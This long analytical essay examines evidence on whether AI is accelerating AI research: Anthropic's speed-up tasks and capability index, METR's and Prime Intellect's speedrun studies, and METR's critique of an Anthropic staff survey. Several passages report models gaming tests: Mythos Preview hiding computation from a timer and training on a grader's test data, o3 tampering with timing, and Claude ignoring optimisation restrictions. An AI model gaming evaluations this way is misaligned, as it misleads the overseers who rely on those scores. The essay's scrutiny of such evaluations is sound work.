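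For one of its checks, Anthropic selected 45 problems from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified that would take an engineer more than an hour, and set a threshold of 50%. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of them and Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, even though Opus 4.6's training speed-up was twice as large. The faulty tests that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified may explain why the score barely rose. Anthropic called its 45 problems valid, but it had chosen them before OpenAI's audit. If many of them have the same faults, a score near 47% may be close to the highest a model can reach without cheating.

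### What the 52× figure measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats for every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The essay doesn't name the task, but the numbers match those for the language-model training task in Anthropic's system cards.

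Over those eleven months, the average speed-up doubled about every two and a half to three months, while METR's time horizon doubled roughly every four. Doubling a speed-up is not the same as doubling the length of task a model can do, so these rates don't mean that Claude improved faster on Anthropic's task than on METR's. In the kernels task, for example, Anthropic estimates that a person needs one hour to reach 4×, eight hours to reach 200×, and forty hours to reach 300×. Going from one hour to eight multiplies the speed-up by 50, but going from eight to forty multiplies it by only 1.5.

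The multiple compares the speed of Claude's code with that of the code it started from, so it depends on how slow the starting code was. Mythos Preview's code was about 13 times as fast as the expert's solution. That is still impressive, but it doesn't show how long the expert would have needed to match it. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the room for improvement and shouldn't be read as a real-world training speed-up. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative.

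The hardware also limits what the test can show. Anthropic's task runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), while companies train their best models on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers have to keep all those chips busy and move data between them, which a CPU task doesn't test. They have also worked on the code for these large training runs for years, so it probably has far less waste left in it than the task's code.

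Even if the 52-fold speed-up is real, its effect on a research project depends on how much of the project's time is spent running training code. If that share is 10%, making the code 52 times as fast shortens the project by just under 10%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also cites. Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude started to write more of the company's code.

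Another Anthropic experiment suggests that success on a small research problem may not carry over to a large one. The company asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

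### Comparing Anthropic's tasks with RE-Bench

RE-Bench also includes kernel optimisation and work on language models, so it is a natural public benchmark to compare with Anthropic's first suite. On RE-Bench, 2024 agents beat human experts when given two hours but lost to them when both had longer. Anthropic compares the training task with four to eight hours of human work, so its result can't show whether Claude would keep its lead over a person who had a week.

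Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with METR's RE-Bench scores. METR timed its experts, while Anthropic estimated how long its reference solutions would take a person. METR also compared people and agents at equal time budgets, whereas Anthropic publishes the best or average result of many attempts. Even a developer's own RE-Bench score is comparable with METR's only if it is based on the same time limit and number of attempts.

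Developers and outsiders also need to treat cheating the same way. METR gave o3 a zero for the RE-Bench runs in which the model had tampered with the timing. Anthropic found similar cheating in its own training task, where Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that the timer didn't cover and left only a lookup in the timed part. In the forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on it.

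Anthropic excluded the trials that its checks flagged, instead of counting them as zero as METR does. It didn't publish the number of excluded trials, so readers can't calculate the result under METR's rule. If Mythos Preview had cheated as often as o3 did (in 5 of 24 runs), counting those trials as zero would have lowered the average speed-up from 52× to about 41×. The choice of rule could matter more for models that cheat more often.

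Anthropic staff also checked by hand every trial with a maximum score. This protects well against cheating on tasks where the company publishes the best run. It works less well where the company publishes an average, because a trial with undetected cheating and a slightly lower score would still count toward it.

Some cheating is less obvious because the model does improve the program, but by breaking the rules. Two older variants of Anthropic's kernel task restricted the allowed optimisations. Anthropic found that its harness, which repeatedly prompted Claude to see whether it could do more, often led Claude to ignore those restrictions, and the automatic grader accepted the results. Anthropic concluded that the scores reflected both skill and willingness to break instructions, and stopped treating these variants as reliable. The kernel scores in the table come from a variant without the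 restrictions.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun has a public record of nearly two years of human improvements to one program, which neither Anthropic's suite nor RE-Bench has. Participants train a model with 124 million parameters until its prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to a target value. In the main contest, everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the shortest training time wins. Each new record starts from the previous winner's published code.

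In April 2026, METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to help classify 77 nanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors. Together, the records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR rated each idea as shallow (changing a setting, for example), moderate, deep or a breakthrough. It also noted whether participants had imported the idea from a paper or software library, adapted it, or invented it for the contest.

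Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times, and invented ones 1.6 times, and these factors multiply to roughly the total. Someone who knew the research literature could therefore have achieved about a 20-fold speed-up without inventing anything. This makes Anthropic's 52× less surprising, since a model that has read the literature can speed up slow code a great deal by applying what it knows. However, Anthropic's task runs on different hardware and may have had more or less room for improvement.

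A small contest can also produce ideas that matter for large models. The contest's third record introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used at much larger scale. Muon was the only new invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the records after January 2025 used methods that contributors had invented. As the easy gains ran out, participants increasingly needed new ideas to set a record.

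Four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, are each credited to a person and an AI agent. The agents were specialised research systems, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had silently ignored a setting for months, a bug the human participants had missed.

METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the agents' four records looked much like recent human ones. If a quarter of recent human records were deep, four chosen at random would include no deep ones about a third of the time. It is also unclear how much human guidance and computing power the agents used, and how many attempts failed first.

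### What a 1% improvement costs

METR published a more controlled comparison in July. Its measure, the *expenditure horizon*, is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The measure works only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, as they did on RE-Bench.

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took about 140 hours and improved the training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records covered in the interviews, so METR raised its estimates by 58%. The result was about 16 hours for a 1% improvement,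 or $2,500 at a wage of $150 an hour.

METR then gave agents built on six models the speedrun code from March 2026, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent run had 32 H100 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so they had only been selecting training runs that were fast by chance.

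The expenditure horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for the two models that made no progress. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of about 4%, so people would have been the better choice at the full budget. The agents spent most of their money on experiments. METR thinks a better harness would have made them cheaper, but doesn't expect it would have raised the largest speed-up they could find.

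The contest's maintainer estimated that he would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked some ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' work mostly "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected other changes because they worked only for the exact target in the contest.

The estimate of human costs is a weak point. METR counted no chip costs for people, although the two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. It also left out most of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. If a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, below GPT-5.5's $160, which reverses their ranking. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400.

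METR chose the March 2026 code partly to avoid contamination. In earlier runs that started from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 named later improvements and applied them from memory. When METR questioned the models, none showed knowledge of records after March 2026. METR also had to change the task several times because agents tried to cheat. In the final version, a protected program controls the clock and calculates the error, which blocks the kind of trick Mythos Preview used in Anthropic's training task.

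### 153 runs on a different speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports much larger gains from a related contest. The company sells AI infrastructure and makes Prime Agent, one of the harnesses in the study, so it has a commercial interest in large experiments like this. It published the runs and the harness, letting others check the results.

Participants in this version try to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible, mostly by improving the optimizer, the method that updates the model's weights. They don't need to make each step faster. Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models. The agents had no internet access, and each run used eight H200 chips. They started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600.

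Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, 17% fewer than the baseline, which closed 81.7% of the gap. Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, closing 53.6% of the gap. Prime Intellect wrote that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the successful ideas resembled those in published research. The models may have learned some of these ideas in training, so cutting off their internet access doesn't show that they discovered the ideas independently.

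The ranking at the top is less clear than the final scores suggest. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising after about a day. Fable 5 ran for 8.7 days in total and Opus 5 for 2.9. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Prime Agent's lead over Kimi's own harness was 44 steps at the end of their best runs, which is also too small to show that Prime Agent is better.

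The size of the gap is also uncertain. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but Prime Intellect's stricter check raised it to 3,290. If the human result would also need 40 more steps under that check, Fable 5 closed about 87% of the gap instead of 82%. The contest had not yet accepted the human result when Prime Intellect published its study.

Most models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single bad run, or blamed it for a crash their own code had caused. Stronger ones reran experiments that gave unclear results and retried old ideas after changing the rest of the program. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents also abandoned good hypotheses after small, weak tests. The best models in Prime Intellect's study avoided this mistake on a task with a precise score, but that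 doesn't show they would avoid it on an open question.

Two models were tested in both studies. In Prime Intellect's study, Opus 4.8 needed 8.3% fewer steps than the baseline and GPT-5.5 needed 1.7% fewer. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% improvement and GPT-5.5 achieved 1%. Opus 4.8 did better in both, but its gain was much larger in Prime Intellect's study. The studies used different measures and run times, and METR's agents started from code that people had been improving for almost two years.

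### Tests by Intology and OpenAI

Intology, the company behind one of the four AI-credited speedrun records, tested agents on its own NanoGPT-Bench in May 2026. According to Prime Intellect, the set-up gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips with no internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

That is much lower than 81.7%, but both percentages depend on the test setup as well as on research ability. Prime Intellect's baseline left more room for improvements to the optimizer, and the best run in its study lasted three times as long. Results also vary by model. In Prime Intellect's study, GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1% of the gap, a tenth as much as Fable 5, although its best run lasted just over a day.

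OpenAI uses the speedrun in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to Prime Intellect, the model gets only one H100 for less than a day. Fable 5's best run used at least 70 times as many chip-hours. If training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, even record-setting code would take about 11 minutes on a single H100, so the model could do at most about 125 full training runs a day. By comparison, GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of the program in METR's test.

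OpenAI's score is therefore a poor guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with a larger budget, and comparing it directly with METR's or Prime Intellect's results would be misleading. In Prime Intellect's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 19% of the gap in the first 24 hours and 36% after six days, so a test that ended after a day would have missed almost half of its improvement.

### Whether the results conflict

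Estimates of human working time show how different the starting points were. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person can make the program in its task four times as fast in four to eight hours. That is equivalent to cutting the running time by 1% about 138 times in a row, or once every 1.7 to 3.5 minutes. METR estimates that a single 1% cut in the speedrun takes 16 hours. By these estimates, each 1% cut took roughly 280 to 550 times as much human work in the speedrun as in Anthropic's task.

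The speedrun became harder in the same way. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of human labour in the early records and $2,500 later, partly because early participants could use ideas that other researchers had already developed. A model that starts from early code can therefore achieve a much larger speed-up than one that starts from recent code, even if the two are equally capable.

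The results are closer together when converted into human hours. At $150 an hour, METR's horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 correspond to about 15 and 22 hours of human work. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's references for four to eight hours of work, and it also beat the 40-hour reference on two of the three tasks that had one. METR's public time horizon for an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. All three results are compatible with models that match or beat what a skilled person can do in one to several days on well-defined technical tasks.

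This agreement is weak, because METR tested other models on the speedrun and its estimates in hours depend on an uncertain estimate of human costs. Under METR's alternative assumptions, the figure for Opus 4.8 ranges from less than one hour to 96 hours. Nothing in these results suggests that Anthropic exaggerated its 52× result, but they do show that it doesn't mean Claude makes frontier training 52 times as fast or research 52 times as productive.

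A better check would test one model from several starting points. The speedrun's old code is a poor starting point because models have memorized the later improvements, so Anthropic's private task is better suited to this check. Anthropic could start Claude from the expert's 4× solution instead of the original code and publish how long people need to improve it further. Claude's score would then be easier to compare with the small improvements in the public speedrun.

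## Anthropic's internal capability index and Epoch's public one

By spring 2026, Anthropic's research tasks no longer separated its models well, so the company added a measure that doesn't depend on a single suite of tasks. This measure, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), uses the method behind Epoch AI's public capabilities index (ECI) and adds Anthropic's private benchmarks.

Anthropic first published AECI results with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the timeline. Under its safety policy, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, so it matters what caused the speedup and whether it lasts. A single large jump can look like the start of a faster trend.

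### What goes into Anthropic's index

Both indices use the formula from item response theory. Anthropic fitted outside results and its own together as one dataset. In April, the dataset had about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but its estimate is less certain when it has only a few.

In the dataset, other companies' models have scores mainly on public benchmarks, while the private scores come from Anthropic's own testing. Only the benchmarks and models that appear in both sets of scores connect them. Anthropic calls this connection sparse and warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch's. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic renamed its index to avoid confusion with Epoch's.

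Readers can't directly compare Claude Opus 5's 162.1 on Anthropic's index with GPT-6 Astra's 167 on Epoch's. Anthropic fixes its scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130, but one fixed score doesn't determine the size of a point. Anthropic's best scores rose by roughly 14 to 16 points a year before Mythos Preview, and Epoch's have risen by about 14 to 15 a year since 2024. This similarity is reassuring only if a point means about the same on both scales. Epoch's series also tracks the best model from any company, while Anthropic's tracks only Claude models.

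An error in the connection between the two indexes matters less for judging whether Claude's progress sped up. If the error shifted or stretched all of Claude's scores equally, it would change how Claude compares with GPT models, but any bend in Claude's own trend would look just as sharp.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. If Anthropic fits its scores by least squares, as Ho and colleagues appear to have done, a benchmark's weight in a model's score is roughly proportional to

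(a × p × (1 − p))²

where a is the benchmark's slope and p is the model's success rate. With equal slopes, a benchmark on which a model scores 95% has only about 4% of the weight of one on which it scores 50%. Even with hundreds of benchmarks in the dataset, Mythos Preview's position may depend on a handful of hard ones. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, and says that another reasonable choice could emphasize or de-emphasize the model's strengths.

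### How the slope ratio works

Anthropic looks for acceleration by choosing a break date, fitting one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and comparing how steeply they rise:

slope ratio = points per year after the break / points per year before the break

A ratio of 1 means progress is steady, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as fast as before. Changing the index's units doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both rates by the same factor. The ratio does depend on the break date, as an invented example shows.

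Suppose a developer releases Models A, B, C and D six months apart, with scores of 130, 135, 140 and 145. Two months after D, it releases Model E, which scores 150. Each rate in the table is based on the first and last scores in the period, instead of a fitted line, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Break date | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Model B | 10 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
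| Release of Model C | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Release of Model D | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |

All three ratios describe the same five models. The ratio is high when the break is late because it compares one short interval with the whole earlier history, and lower when the break is early because the jump is averaged with slower progress. The ratio also depends on release dates. If the developer had released E two months later with the same capabilities, the last ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 3.0.

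Anthropic used three break dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The chart in its April card gives a rate of 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rates are 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Anthropic announced Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the higher ratio depends on a gap of only 61 days. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

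Anthropic fits its lines only to models that advance its own frontier, and uses each model's best result across its thinking and effort settings. This leaves few data points. Taking the best result can also favour newer models if they have more settings, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### Anthropic's checks and its explanation

To test whether the bend depended on a few inputs, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and repeated the calculation. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable, but doesn't give the individual results. It also repeated the whole fit as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether Mythos Preview was unusual or every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Anthropic doesn't state the outcome of this second test.

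The missing outcome would be useful because Ho and colleagues' similar method falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. If several older Claude models also had ratios near 2 at release, the lower figure for Mythos Preview would be unremarkable.

Anthropic's error bars may also be too narrow. The company refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Because the refits share most of their benchmarks, the results of a simple average would vary only half as much as they would across new sets of benchmarks of the original size. The index isn't a simple average, but unless Anthropic corrects for this overlap, the real uncertainty could be about twice what the error bars show.

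Anthropic accepts that its capability trend bent upward before Mythos Preview, but does not accept that AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the advances it could identify came from human research without significant help from the models available at the time. This is its most direct evidence and the hardest for readers to check, because Anthropic keeps the advances secret. It says it gave outside reviewers more detail.

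Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked mainly at positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

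Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview can't have caused the bend, because the bend reflects work done before that model existed. That is correct, but an earlier Claude model could have contributed, and only the interviews address that possibility. Anthropic adds that faster work by its staff doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor, partly because research also needs computing power.

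### The scores after Mythos Preview

Later models provide a better test than the April data of whether Mythos Preview marked the start of faster progress or a one-time jump. If progress had sped up, its successors should have moved further and further above the old trend, whereas after a one-time jump they should have stayed about the same distance above it.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, the first successor to Mythos Preview, nine days after that model. Its card put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same trend. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post by thezvi about the card, attributes the gap between the two models to Mythos Preview's larger size.

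| Model | Date | AECI | 95% range | Benchmarks for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 154.1, from the May card | – | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.3, from the May card | – | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, best version | April 2026 | 158.9, from the June card | 156.2–162.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 155.5 | – | 11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 |
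| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |

Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, so scores from different cards don't match exactly. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 benchmarks instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches, but it recalculated scores for two older models on the same 11. Mythos Preview still led Opus 4.7 by 4.2 points, compared with about 4.5 based on the April figures, despite the large change in benchmarks.

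Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. The company interprets this as a single upward jump, after which scores rose at the old rate. The scores support that interpretation, since Mythos 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher than the best version of Mythos Preview, while the old trend predicts a rise of 2.3 points over nine weeks.

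The result also rules out the steepest rate from April, 67.4 points a year. At that rate, Mythos 5 should have scored about 170, which is well above its 95% range and slightly above it even if the real range is twice as wide. Anthropic also calls the result inconsistent with the kind of compounding acceleration its safety policy is concerned with. That claim is too strong for a doubling, because at 28.8 points a year, nearly twice the old rate, the expected score is about 164, which is inside Anthropic's published range.

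Opus 5 came out in late July, which allows a longer test. If the rate of improvement had doubled to 28.8 points a year after April, Opus 5 should have scored about 167.4, just above its published range. That is some evidence against a doubling, but not if the real uncertainty is twice as large as the published range suggests. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5, the score rose at about 11 points a year, a little below the old trend.

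However, Opus 5 weakens the idea that model size alone explains the jump. Anthropic notes that it is the first Opus-class model above the trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on it. The score rose 6.6 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, whereas the old trend would predict a rise of two or three points over that time. Part of the rise may come from the change of benchmarks. Anthropic may also have applied methods it developed for Mythos models to a smaller one. The company doesn't see a further change in the trend, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

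Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. A strict reading of the rule would include Opus 5, since its point estimate was the highest so far. Leaving it out doesn't hide an acceleration, because Opus 5 came six weeks after Mythos 5 and scored only 0.8 points more, which would make the latest part of the line less steep.

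As with Epoch's index, AECI can stay steady while performance on AI research tasks changes more. For Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a harder version of its language-model training task, which starts from already optimised reference code. Opus 5 made that code 14.2 times as fast on average, compared with 8.4 times for Mythos 5, but it did worse than Mythos 5 on the forecasting and compiler tasks. The two models score nearly the same on AECI because the index combines such differences into one number.

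Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 followed in the autumn. Their distance from the old trend can further test whether the jump has stayed the same size, provided that readers compare their scores with earlier models' scores as recalculated in the same card.

### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

On the most dramatic reading of the April figures, Anthropic progressed at 4.3 times its usual rate for two months, making 8.6 months of ordinary progress. In May, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued instead that Mythos Preview was near trend.

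The eight-month figure is probably too high. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, a rise of eight points takes about six months. The fitted line implies a rise of 11 points instead, perhaps because it starts below Opus 4.6's own score. Figures from the Opus 4.7 card put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, this second estimate is about seven months of progress between the two announcements.

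The two-month figure is also misleading, because it counts the time between announcements. Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, only 19 days after the company announced Opus 4.6, so most of the work on it must have happened before Opus 4.6 came out. The scores show that Mythos Preview was a large step up from Opus 4.6, but they can't show that Anthropic's researchers did eight months of work in two.

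Part of the disagreement is about which trend to use. Mythos Preview can be far above Anthropic's own trend and still close to the industry's best if Anthropic's previous models were behind their competitors. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive result. His conversion may contain errors, since the score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't seem to match Epoch's. A conversion that only shifts and stretches the scale can't remove a bend from Anthropic's own series. If the bend becomes smaller, either the conversion must have treated high and low scores differently or the comparison must have included other companies' models.

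Outside results suggest the jump was real, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines security benchmarks into a separate index and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. But cybersecurity was one of Mythos Preview's greatest strengths, so its lead in general ability was probably smaller. If many of the hardest benchmarks in Anthropic's index are security tests, they could account for part of the bend.

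Epoch AI also distinguishes between an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April, which can explain some of the conflicting impressions of the model. The difference affects other comparisons too. For example, METR's public time horizon of at least 16 hours is for an early version, so it isn't a suitable check on the April version's score.

Mythos Preview's score isn't precise enough to show on its own that the model was above the old trend. The bottom of its published range is 156.2, about three points above the trend, but if the real uncertainty is twice as large, the bottom falls to about 153.5, almost on the trend line. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 make a chance result less likely, because they were also five to six points above where the old trend would have been by then. Together, the scores support a jump worth about five months of ordinary progress, but not a lasting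 rate four times as high. A smaller acceleration is still possible.

### What outsiders can calculate

Anyone can fit the same kind of index to public benchmark scores and calculate a slope ratio for Claude, because the method and Epoch's data are public and Anthropic publishes its models' results on many outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for instance, lists several models' scores for computer use, knowledge work and difficult academic questions. Trying every break date and leaving out one benchmark at a time would show how easily the ratio changes, but it wouldn't reproduce the AECI.

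Some of the public results on Anthropic's page come from models running with safeguards, which may lower their scores on certain tests. Mythos Preview was never generally available, so most outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own results for it. But Anthropic let Epoch AI and METR test the model before the announcement.

An outsider would need the private scores to reproduce the AECI itself. Those scores also need checking, because a mistake may affect some generations of models more than others. In June, Anthropic found that the measured speed-ups in its language-model training task had depended on which processor each run used. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, the average for Mythos Preview rose by 43% to 60.8×, while the average for Opus 4.6 rose by only 2%. Anthropic doesn't say whether this task is part of the index, but similar errors in the index's tests could create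 or hide a bend in its trend.

A company may also improve its models on the tests its researchers look at every day. Ho and colleagues found no clear sign of this in public scores, but they couldn't examine private ones. The simplest check would be for Anthropic to rerun its calculation without the private benchmarks and publish the result. A similar bend would show that the private tests hadn't caused it. If the bend disappeared, either the private tests had measured an improvement that the public ones missed, or Anthropic had optimised its models for the private tests.

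A list of the benchmarks, with the fitted difficulty and slope of each, would help readers tell these explanations apart. They could calculate how much each test contributed to Mythos Preview's score and check whether a few security or coding tests had produced most of the jump. Anthropic could publish this list without revealing any tasks, and could replace the names of sensitive tests with broad labels such as "private coding test". If it also published its refits at earlier release dates, readers could see how often its method had raised a false alarm. None of this would show how much of the improvement was due to AI assistance, because that evidence is in the interviews and research records.

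## Anthropic's staff survey and output figures

In February 2026, Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, that the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before, and that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August.

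Outsiders can't repeat the survey or count lines in a private codebase. But METR saw the survey questions and some unpublished evidence, and anyone can check whether Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other and with outside studies of AI and productivity.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's task suites were nearly saturated, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It therefore relied mainly on the survey and on employees' impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

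In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that a better harness and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic also asked people in infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It set no pass mark in advance.

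Eleven people answered that a replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with such improvements, and two that it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that contradicted this, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

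Anthropic's headline result depends on the follow-up, which consisted of five private conversations and changed the result a great deal. If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, five positive answers would mean, with 95% confidence, that between 14% and 56% of all technical staff held that view. With no positive answers, the range would be 0% to 19%.

The employees' comments are more informative than the count. Employees reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, revise its plans when it learned something new, and keep track of large codebases. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some help it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. Anthropic also examined how staff used Claude Code and found many real tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are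 direct evidence against full automation, because full automation requires a model to do the whole job.

METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 gives some support to the comments. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, which means it should complete about 26% of 40-hour tasks, under the earlier assumption about how success falls with task length. But METR's original confidence interval ran up to 66 hours, and a horizon that long would imply a success rate of about 61%.

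### METR's objections

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used the survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. On 8 May, about three months after the model's release, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

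One of its main objections is that the lowest possible answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached that safety level. The table containing the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this framing plausibly influenced participants but rates the problem as minor.

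It also criticises Anthropic for contacting only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The procedure could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic didn't ask the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question. Following up with everyone would have avoided this.

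Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could accelerate progress enough to cause the harms Anthropic worries about without fully automating research. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was therefore uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

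METR accepted the overall conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original Risk Report alone.

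Some of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision in February, because the public had not yet used the model. The same evidence isn't available for Claude Mythos Preview, because METR's review doesn't cover it and Anthropic never released it generally. A lack of public reports is also weak evidence about what a model does inside AI companies, where it has access to private code and large amounts of computing power.

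### The miscounted answer and Anthropic's veto

Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR objected that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not given a direct answer, so Anthropic could not accurately claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

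Removing one person raises the upper limit of the 95% range only from 19% to 20%. But readers of the Risk Report could not have found the mistake, because they did not see the answers or the correspondence.

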